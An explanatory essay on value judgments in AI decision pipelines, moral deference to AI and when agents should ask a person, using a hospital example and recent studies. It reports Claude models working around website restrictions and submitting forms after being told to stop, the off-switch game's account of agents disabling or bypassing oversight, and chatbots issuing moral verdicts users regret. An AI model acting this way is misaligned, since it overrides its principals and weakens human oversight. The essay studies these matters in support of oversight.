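The scores are equally trustworthy in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is three times as likely to get a high score in group A as in the other group. No program can meet all three standards unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. More data would not show which standard to give up.

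Under Jeffrey's approach, a program would give the judge only a probability, such as "60 per cent" or "20 per cent", and the judge would decide what it justifies, though Johnson cites evidence that risk scores sway judges' rulings. The approach also would not settle what the percentages refer to. Records show who was rearrested, which is an imperfect guide to who committed a crime, so even a program that predicted rearrest perfectly could mislead a judge who wanted to know about crime. Johnson describes work by Johndrow and Lum that rejects such data as a neutral measure because of bias against Black people.

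### Before the clinician signs

In the hospital pipeline, the first value judgment is the choice of objective. Ranking the treatments by months of survival treats a month on chemotherapy as worth exactly as much as a month at home for every patient, though the ranking looks factual because months are easy to count. If a patient values a month on chemotherapy less than a month at home, 14 months on chemotherapy are better for her than 8 months at home only if she values each one at more than 8/14, or about 57 per cent, of a month at home.

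The objective then affects which options the agent keeps. Imagine a third treatment that gives one patient in ten three more years and the rest five months. Its average is 8.1 months, so a planning agent that ranks treatments by average survival would discard it. A patient whose daughter is getting married in two years might prefer it if the other two treatments offer little hope of living that long. She could accept all of the agent's probabilities and still rank the treatments differently, because she cares about living until the wedding rather than about average survival.

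A threshold is involved whenever one agent passes a finding to another. If the records agent sees a spot on a scan that has a 30 per cent chance of being a new tumour, and the prognosis agent accepts only "spread" or "no spread", the records agent faces the same problem as the pathologists with their borderline slides. Small doubts also accumulate. If a plan relies on three independent findings, each 90 per cent certain, the chance that all three are true is only 73 per cent, and the finished document may not mention any of these doubts. Jeffrey's remedy can't help with the nurse's note that the records agent left out, because the omission left no claim to attach a probability to.

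The forecasts also combine many patients into one figure. If a treatment adds six months for 60 of every 100 patients and takes four months from the other 40, it adds two months on average. Sometimes better information can separate the groups. Johnson cites the sleeping drug Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials had not accounted for differences in metabolism, and about twenty years later researchers found that women were receiving nearly twice the dose they should. When nobody can tell in advance who will gain and who will lose, patients may disagree about whether the treatment is worth the risk. If the orchestrator also allocates scarce beds, it has to weigh one patient's interests against another's, and ranking patients by months gained, by need or by time spent waiting will put different people first.

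Finally, the orchestrator writes the summary. It can call the second option "comfort care at home" or "no active treatment". It can report that one patient in five has serious complications from chemotherapy or that four in five avoid them. Both versions are accurate, but they draw attention to different things. Words for probability also involve unstated thresholds, since "likely" could cover anything from 55 to 95 per cent. The clinician then reads "chemotherapy recommended", which combines all these judgments with the forecast, so he can't tell which of them he would reject.

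### How much of the division can be rescued

People can still control the choices that matter to them, even if no stage of the pipeline is purely factual. Dressel's test for identifying those choices is that an expert's influence is illegitimate when it removes options people may care about, without their consent and because of the expert's own values. Under this test, an expert could legitimately use a technical shortcut that leaves every treatment available and in the same order, but could not discard comfort care because it scores poorly on survival.

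Reporting probabilities is the easiest part of keeping value judgments separate from factual ones. The prognosis agent can give a range when reasonable models produce different estimates, and specify exactly what it is predicting and for which kind of patient. The planning agent can list the options it rejected and why. To keep the list short, it could leave out treatments that are medically impossible for this patient and show those it rejected because of a value judgment.

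People can also set the thresholds, but who should set them depends on the threshold. A hospital committee can decide in advance how bad a missed infection is compared with an unnecessary course of antibiotics, and publish its decision. It should not decide what a month at home is worth to a particular patient. Few patients could state q as a percentage, but the pipeline can turn the break-even point into a question about whether she would give up a month on chemotherapy for seventeen days at home. If she would, comfort care suits her better on these forecasts.

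No one could answer such a question about every threshold in a pipeline. The software can rerun the plan with different thresholds and refer the decision to a person only when the recommendation changes. This would leave most of the small judgments to the agents, with little harm. But the rerun tests only the assumptions that somebody thought to vary, and it cannot restore the nurse's note unless it uses the original records. Asking the patient what she most wants to avoid, before any agent starts work, would be an easier way to learn that she dreads dying on a ward.

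## Could an AI be trusted to make moral choices for people?

Asking the patient what she dreads works only if she is able and willing to answer. If she is exhausted or torn, she may instead ask the hospital what she ought to do. A planning agent can answer that question as fluently as it drafts a plan. The hospital may also want help with moral questions that no single patient can settle, such as which of two people gets the last bed. Philosophers call it moral deference when someone accepts a moral judgment because somebody else made it, without understanding the reasons for it.

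### Reasons to defer

Even philosophers who dislike moral deference allow some of it. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) recounts Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. When women he knows call a man sexist, he often can't see why. Jones thinks he should take their word for it, because he has good reason to distrust his own judgment. A clinician who tends to favour patients like himself is in much the same position, and an AI without that bias could correct him.

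An AI may also take more into account than a person would. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Earlier researchers had scored AI models' open-ended analyses against these lists and judged them inadequate. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write their own lists. In 100 cases, GPT-5.4's lists covered 88 per cent of the philosophers' points and Claude Opus 4.6's covered 89 per cent, compared with 68 and 71 per cent for their open-ended answers. Across eleven models, the points that only the models listed outnumbered those that only the philosophers listed by more than two to one.

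But a list of considerations doesn't show how to weigh them. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86 per cent, slightly more than the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, but few people would want it to allocate hospital beds. GPT-5.4's lists came out best, but GPT-5.4 also helped to judge which points each list missed. The result is a good reason to let an AI remind clinicians of what they have overlooked, but a weaker reason to let it make the decision.

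Consistency is another possible advantage, since two patients in the same situation should get the same answer. A minimal test is whether a model's choices fit any ranking. If it treats cruelty as worse than disloyalty, disloyalty as worse than sacrilege, and sacrilege as worse than cruelty, no ranking fits. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse. Each model faced twelve sets of comparisons, covering six levels of severity with each pair shown in both orders. The choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but in only eight of those was the model at least 90 per cent likely to follow the ranking on every pair. Swapping which wrong came first changed the results in 26 of 30 cases, and in one of them Grok's ranking almost reversed.

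Wasson and colleagues note that people are also sensitive to the order of options, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Reasoning may help a lot. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports several measures of bias, with zero meaning no bias. On one measure, Claude Opus 5 scored −0.32 with reasoning off and 0.02 with reasoning at its maximum. But on another, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.22 without reasoning and 0.32 with a little reasoning. So a hospital that wants consistent answers has to test the exact model and settings it plans to use.

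Finally, people like AI's moral advice. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the New York Times. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. The Decoder reported that nuance was the only quality on which the two did not differ significantly. These ratings measure readers' impressions, which style can affect. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this objection to an earlier study by Aharoni and colleagues, which compared an AI with undergraduates.

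### How people take moral advice from an AI

People are wary of the idea of moral advice from AI. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies by Myers and Everett with more than 2,600 participants, who trusted human advisers more than AI ones even when both gave the same advice. Researchers at the Wharton business school likewise say in ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) that most people accept AI for data-driven decisions but doubt its ability to make moral ones.

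This distrust may not affect how much the advice influences people. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave participants everyday dilemmas between selfish and generous acts, followed by AI-written advice. Participants who believed the advice came from a human philosopher rated its source as more trustworthy than did those who knew it came from an AI, but they were no more persuaded by it. In a second study, the researchers first had an AI give participants either apt or irrelevant advice. The quality of this early advice made no difference to how much the AI's later advice influenced them.

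The third study varied the reasons. Good reasons persuaded people no more than a recommendation without reasons did, though absurd ones may have dissuaded them. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer separately and accept it if it seems good enough. This is worse than deferring to a source with a good record, because the users ignored the record. The finding also weakens a common defence of AI advisers, that they give reasons and so leave the user to judge.

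### What advice cannot pass on

Hills has the best-developed account of why moral deference seems odd. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of the reasons, give that explanation in her own words, and draw the right conclusion in similar cases. People acquire these abilities by practice. Being told that an act is wrong can give someone knowledge, but it usually doesn't give her these abilities, just as a description of swimming doesn't teach someone to swim. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

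Suppose an agent correctly tells the clinician that the younger of two patients should have the last bed. He can act on the answer, but he can't explain it to the other patient's family, and he won't notice when the next pair of patients differs in a way that matters. The second problem is more serious for oversight, because people who review moral recommendations need to notice such differences, and deferring to the agent doesn't develop that ability.

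Other philosophers doubt that there is much to explain. Markovits argues that acting on good moral advice can be as worthy as taking medicine a doctor recommends. Sliwa points out that the usual examples feature people who don't know that killing the innocent is wrong, and that we are troubled by this ignorance rather than by their asking for help. Hills herself concludes that a virtuous person would rarely choose to defer, but that people with poor judgment may do better to follow someone else's.

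McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, argues that if there are moral facts, it is puzzling that deferring to a moral expert seems suspect when deferring to a chemist does not. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* answers that a supposed moral expert usually looks like an equal, and people have little reason to defer to an equal. On that view, an AI could earn deference by proving to be a better judge. But it could not build a track record on questions such as who deserved the last hospital bed, because no later event shows who was right.

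The patient's own choice is different again, because it depends on what she cares about and not on a moral truth that an expert might know better. An AI could help her work out what matters to her, for instance by asking what she would miss most, but an answer that ignored her preferences would be wrong even if it sounded wise.

Another question is who answers for the result. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, contrast an AI with a doctor or lawyer, whose clients can question the advice and seek redress when it fails. According to Catholic World News, in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists in October 2026 that legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility, and held that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. That position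 still allows people to use AI in such decisions. A committee that adopts a rule for allocating beds, publishes it and hears complaints can answer for the decisions software makes under it, though legal responsibility is a separate question.

### Two patients, one kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on a choice hospitals face when two patients need a kidney and only one kidney is available. It reused scenarios that earlier studies had put to people, to compare the models' answers directly with theirs.

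In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. The models mostly agreed with the human majority in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but not about dependents, where Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer. A second experiment compared eight kinds of patient, combining age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). The 289 human participants generally put age before drinking, but would choose a healthy older patient who rarely drank over a younger one who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission. Many models put drinking first. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and two others always chose the lighter drinker.

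The models shared most of people's individual preferences but combined them differently and more rigidly. The models agreed with people almost completely when one patient was better on every count, and differed from them most in cases where people disagreed with each other.

The models also showed little indecision. Across the fourteen scenarios of the first experiment, 17 per cent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent of the models' answers. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in most scenarios and the models very rarely. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but still much less than people did. Offering other ways to abstain, such as "I need more information", changed little.

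It isn't obvious that a model should reproduce the human spread of answers. If 17 per cent of people would give the kidney to the other patient, a hospital should not do so 17 per cent of the time. The hospital needs to know that people disagree about the case. It is harder to defend a model that never opts for a coin flip. When two patients have equal claims, a coin gives each the same chance, while a model that always picks one will tend to pick for the same reason every time. If every hospital used that model, the same kind of patient would lose everywhere.

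The scenarios were simplified, without tissue matching or waiting-list rules, and the human participants came mostly from Western, educated populations. The models are also old, and newer tests have measured different things. For example, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), which includes Claude models tested in October 2026, compares how models and people rate the motives and character of people in short scenarios. A model that judges people too charitably could mislead a clinician who asks whether a relative is pressuring a patient into treatment. But such results don't show whether current models have learned to hesitate when deciding who should receive a kidney.

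### What people already hand over

Many people ask chatbots for moral verdicts on their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for situations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call it "value judgment distortion potential" when a user delegates moral judgments to the AI, and "action distortion potential" when a user delegates actions or decisions that depend on values. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

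| Severity | Value judgments | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | User sometimes asks for the AI's opinion but keeps authority: 1 in 70 | User seeks direction on minor decisions: 1 in 47 |
| Moderate | User regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong: 1 in 210 | User regularly delegates some significant decisions: 1 in 113 |
| Severe | User systematically hands over moral judgment: 1 in 2,100 | User hands over many decisions in many areas of life: 1 in 6,000 |

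Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases involving value judgments each day. At least moderate potential for some kind of distortion appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about health, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

In most of these conversations, the user asked for the verdict. People wanted to know whether they were in the wrong, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "manipulative" without asking what the users valued in a relationship. Others asked Claude to write complete messages to lovers and relatives. Some who sent them regretted it immediately, and one summary of such cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me".

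Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having made a judgment or taken an action that was not really their own, but it stayed high when they had acted on false beliefs. A company that trained its models on such ratings could therefore reward moral verdicts that people later regret. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, and found that its scores did little to encourage or discourage this behaviour.

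The study counts conversations that could lead to harm, whether or not harm followed. Peter would appear in its figures for asking whether a remark was sexist, even if the answer was right and helped him. Another Claude model classified the conversations. Its ratings fell within one level of a human rater's more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they would miss anyone who regretted a decision but didn't return to say so.

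Lasting dependence is even harder to detect. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) proposes three conditions for it: a person takes a belief from the AI's output, acts on it, and continues to be guided by it. She can meet all three and still feel that she made up her own mind.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno are concerned with how AI advice affects a whole society. If millions of people consult a few similar systems, their decisions may become more alike, and values that developers chose may spread unnoticed. People's changed behaviour then becomes training data for the next models. They acknowledge that most research so far measures whether people are willing to consult AI, not whether they adopt its advice without checking it. They also grant that AI advice can improve bad decisions, reach people who can't afford a professional, and suggest options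 people would not have considered. It could even make decisions more varied by giving marginalised people access to new resources. Whether a patient gains therefore depends on what she would have had instead. She may gain a great deal from a chatbot if she has nobody to talk to at midnight, but may lose if her doctor uses it to avoid a difficult conversation.

### Knowing an AI's values

Herrmann and colleagues proved that handing over every possible decision to an AI would require near-perfect alignment. A hospital that wants to delegate only some moral choices still has to predict what the AI will do in cases where nobody has tested it.

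Average test results are a poor guide to how a model ranks moral wrongs. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets, so a hospital that relied on it would have been misled about the values behind the model's answers.

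Developers can try to instil values through training, but the evidence on whether these values carry over to new situations is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This almost eliminated the models' misbehaviour in a test built from fictional dilemmas, even though the test placed the models in the dilemmas themselves instead of asking them for advice. Training on Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that act well, also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test raised the test score but did not improve results in separate audits.

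Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who saw some training carry over and some fail to in the way Lindsey describes. A good score on cases like those in the training data is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in other cases. A hospital buying a model should test it on dilemmas that its developer has never seen, and on situations of a different kind.

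A hospital could test how well an AI predicts patients' own choices by having it predict what each of 200 patients will choose, then asking them. Suppose it is right about 180. If the hospital let the AI decide for everyone else, about one patient in ten would get a treatment they would not have chosen, when asking them would have taken a few minutes. Such predictions are more useful when a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, because the family would also be guessing.

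### Drawing on many people's values

If no developer has the standing to choose an AI's values, perhaps the public does. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the principles that had broad support. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

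Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine looks for agreement within a group by drafting a statement that members are likely to endorse, collecting their criticisms and revising it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and that participants' views moved closer together. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the preferences of more than 1,000 people with the company's written rules for its models, and the company changed some of those rules as a result.

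These methods can give people more reason to accept a set of default rules than if a company had relied on its own judgment. They can't guarantee that the model will follow the rules, which depends on how well its training generalises. The organisers also still decide whom to invite, what to ask and how much support a rule needs.

Learning directly from people's decisions has limits too. Dickerson and colleagues trained four language models on 30 kidney-allocation decisions by each of 132 people, then had the models predict ten more by each person. Training raised the best model's accuracy from 58 to 77 per cent. A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached 78 per cent, so the language model's only advantage was that people can talk to it. The trained models also learned to choose a coin flip, but in more than 60 per cent of the cases where they did so, the person had made a definite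 choice.

Combining people's values can also fail without any fault in the software. Suppose that three members of a hospital committee rank the grounds for allocating a bed:

| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | Need | Months gained | Time waited |
| Member 2 | Months gained | Time waited | Need |
| Member 3 | Time waited | Need | Months gained |

Two of the three committee members put need above months gained, two put months gained above time waited, and two put time waited above need. An AI that followed the majority on every pair would represent the committee faithfully but fail Wasson and colleagues' consistency test, because the majority preferences form a circle. Someone has to decide which of those preferences to override, and more data about what the members prefer won't show which one.

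A committee can set a rule for allocating beds, where the hospital needs one rule for everyone, but not for how a patient spends her last months. If 70 per cent of the public would choose comfort care, a patient still can't tell from that figure whether she is among the other 30 per cent. A public consultation could establish that each patient should make such choices herself, but the pipeline would then have to recognise such a choice when it came up and stop to ask her.

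## When should an AI stop and ask a person?

A pipeline that asked the patient about every detail would wear her out, but one that never asked would make choices that belong to her. Its agents need a way to tell when her answer is worth the interruption, which depends on how unsure they are about what she wants, how reliable her answer would be, and how much of a burden asking would be.

### The off-switch game

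*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the extreme case, in which a person can turn the agent off. A machine with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable its off switch even if it doesn't care about its own survival, because it can't achieve the goal once it has been turned off. The robot in the game instead tries to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person; propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

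Suppose the planning agent has drafted an email telling the patient's daughter how long her mother is likely to live. Four in five patients would welcome this, and for them the email is worth +10. The fifth would rather tell her daughter herself, or not at all, and for her the email is worth −20, since nobody can unsend it. Not sending it is worth 0. The agent can't distinguish the two kinds of patient, so sending the email without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average.

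If the agent asks someone who always answers correctly, the email goes out only when it is welcome, and the average rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind never does worse by asking such a person, and does better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This is because the person vetoes only actions that would have worked against the agent's own goal.

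Real people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer at rate e, a welcome email goes out with probability 1 − e and an unwelcome one with probability e. Asking is then worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This value is more than 4 as long as the person is wrong less than one time in three. If the person answered by tossing a coin, the value would fall to 2, and the agent would do better to ignore them. How accurate the person has to be depends on how sure the agent already is.

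| Agent's probability that the email is welcome | Best choice without asking | Value of that choice | Asking is better if the person errs less than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Don't send | 0 | 33% |
| 67% | Either | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | Send | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | Send | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | Send | 9.7 | 2% |
| 100% | Send | 10 | Never better |

If the agent is completely unsure which of two options is right, anyone who does better than a coin toss is worth asking, but if it is 99 per cent sure, it should ask only someone who is almost always right.

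The value of asking also depends on who answers. The patient will rarely be wrong about whether she wants her daughter told, unless she misunderstands the question. A clinician guessing at her wishes might be wrong four times in ten. At that error rate, asking him is worth 3.2, which is less than sending the email without asking. In learning to defer, a router sends each case to whoever is more likely to get it right. A value-sensitive choice is different because the agent is trying to predict the patient's own wishes. The payoffs also leave out her decision right. If she has the right to decide who hears her prognosis, the agent should ask her even when it could predict her answer almost perfectly.

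A single error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err less when more is at stake. At one setting of their formula, the person would block 27 per cent of welcome emails but let through only 12 per cent of unwelcome ones, and asking would be worth about 5.4. They also derived a general result for an agent whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Compared with its best alternative, the agent's gain from asking is

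σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π′ is how fast the person's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, E is an average over the agent's beliefs, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The second term is what the agent would lose if the person overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because people don't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

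### An agent that is sure it is right

The most serious difficulty for this approach, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that an agent certain of its aim has no reason to ask anyone who ever makes mistakes. Sometimes the agent is right not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But the agent will reason the same way if it is certain of the wrong aim. A planning agent that had learned that patients always want the longest possible life would treat a request for comfort care as a mistake.

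An overconfident agent can fail to ask when it should, even if it is not certain. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients would welcome the email, that the agent believes 99 per cent would, and that the patient misunderstands the question one time in twenty. The agent calculates that sending is worth 9.7 and asking 9.4, so it sends. In fact, sending is worth 4 and asking 7.4. Because the agent is overconfident, it does not ask, and so it does not find out that it is overconfident.

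An agent also becomes less uncertain as it learns, which reduces its incentive to ask. In the game, the person's response is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that an agent with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide. For example, a hospital agent could read the patient's messages to her daughter instead of asking the patient. The agent can't work out from the payoffs whether this is acceptable.

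The game also assumes that the agent wants what the person wants but doesn't know what that is. If training had given the planning agent a bonus of 25 for every email it sent, even an unwelcome email would be worth +5 to it. It would then gain nothing from learning the patient's wishes, however unsure of them it was. Uncertainty makes an agent willing to accept correction only if its aims are already close to its principal's.

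Making agents more unsure than the evidence warrants would lead them to ask too often. Suppose 99 per cent of patients would welcome the email, but the agent estimates that only 80 per cent would. It will ask, and if the person answering errs one time in ten, asking is worth 8.9, while simply sending the email is worth 9.7. The patient also has to deal with the question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that an agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that exaggerated doubt loses more value as the number of options grows. Even when the agent is well calibrated, asking burdens the person. In the original example, with a person who errs one time in ten, asking is worth 6.8, which is 2.8 more than sending the email without asking, so it is worthwhile only if the burden of the interruption is less than 2.8.

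### How often a coding agent asks

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used two sets of records of actual use. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single use of other software, such as running a program or sending a message. The second set came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so Claude classified features such as how complex each task was, why work stopped and whether a person was involved.

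Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often as tasks became harder. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. That is what the off-switch game would lead one to expect of an agent with some sense of its own uncertainty. The most common reasons, from samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions, were these:

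| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical facts it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
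| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

Only the last reason in Claude's column matches the game, in which the agent proposes one action and the person allows or forbids it. The first reason is more useful for value-sensitive choices because the user sees alternatives. A third of the stops were for information or access that Claude needed to do the work, and we can learn little from them about its readiness to let a person decide.

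Counting Claude's questions does not show whether they were the right ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect how often it asks. A stronger test would measure how often the answers changed what Claude did next.

As users gained experience with Claude Code, they more often let it run without approving individual actions, but they also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run this way in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Those with around ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, and argues that regulators should not require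 a person to approve every action.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Fewer than a third of the interruptions supplied context or a correction, and users often stopped Claude because it was slow. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. It is also unclear how carefully newcomers read the approval prompts they answered. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic has since made an automatic check the default, so newcomers no longer start out approving each action themselves.

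By contrast, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls by customers' agents on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. An agent can ask more questions on a hard task and still take a larger share of its actions unsupervised, because hard tasks have many more steps.

Of all the calls, 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way. The 0.8 per cent that appeared irreversible still amount to about 8,000 actions. If these were as likely as other actions to lack human involvement, about 2,200 of them went ahead without it.

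The 73 per cent figure is probably too high. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as involving no person, but that it sometimes found a person where there was none, for instance when the agent was processing a message somebody had written. Other errors could go either way. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, and customers may have reviewed actions later without Anthropic seeing it. Sampling individual calls also gives extra weight to long jobs. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where a user can run the code to see whether it works, but there is no equivalent test for an action such as sending the wrong email to a patient's daughter.

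### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also give their models instructions about when to stop. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. OpenAI's Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026, publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human oversight.

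Some of the Spec's examples, which Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes, concern agents that handle money or security:

- An agent booking a business trip first proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and then stays within them even if going over would serve the user better.
- An agent with permission to pay a supplier's regular bills under $5,000 stops if the supplier's bank details change.
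- An agent applying security rules from a company's internal website asks for confirmation if the page tells it to turn off two-factor authentication.
- An agent told to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit failure and ask whether the user will pay.

These rules apply however confident the agent is. An agent that was 99 per cent sure of the new bank details might calculate that it should pay, but under the Spec it would still have to stop. This is a sensible protection against overconfidence if somebody has thought of the warning sign beforehand.

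Other rules limit how many questions the model asks. If a user has asked the model to prevent impulsive orders of sweets and later requests a chocolate cake, the model should ask one question and then order the cake. If the user requests cupcakes for a child's class, the model should not ask at all.

The Spec also limits how an agent may use its predictions of what someone would want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage that tells the model to help users reflect, for example before they send an angry email, but not to treat its forecast of their eventual decision as one they have already made. By this standard, the planning agent could not email the daughter on the basis of a prediction alone, even a good one. The revised Spec also requires the model to support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and forbids it to avoid a restriction by delegating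 the task. In a hospital pipeline, the second rule would prevent the planning agent from having another agent send an email that it may not send itself.

Users can now waive the rule that a model should limit and report the side effects of its actions, which loosens control. Another rule has the model treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test, unless users explicitly instruct otherwise. Thezvi regrets the change to the first rule and criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once, so they give little guidance on hard cases. A changed bank account is an easy case, but a nurse's note that a patient dreads dying on a ward is harder because nothing marks it as a reason to stop.

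Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and virtue, whereas the Spec, as Mowshowitz notes, consists of principles and rules of action. It is easier to check whether a model has followed a rule about bank details than whether it has shown good character. Character might carry over to situations that no rule mentions, though research on whether trained values generalise gives only mixed support for this. Both kinds of guidance describe an aim, and OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully live up to the Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

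### Working around a restriction

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* says the company classed most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some models submitted real forms, in one case after being told to stop before the final step. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

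A restriction is an answer somebody has given in advance. An agent that works around one is acting without the person, which is the first option in the off-switch game, although in these cases it may have been pursuing its assigned task rather than trying to escape control. The report describes incidents and doesn't give a rate for how often Claude stopped as it should, so it is consistent with the finding that Claude Code asks more on harder tasks. But it does show that asking questions in one setting doesn't guarantee stopping in another.

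Part of the explanation may be that an agent running unattended sometimes has nobody to ask and can only act or stop. In the email example, acting is worth 4 and stopping is worth 0, so an agent that maximised expected value would act. Training can strengthen this tendency. If an agent earns 1 for finishing a task by any route and 0 for stopping, it never gains by stopping. If its trainers notice only one improper workaround in twenty, they would have to make the penalty 19 times as large as the reward to bring the average reward for such workarounds down to zero.

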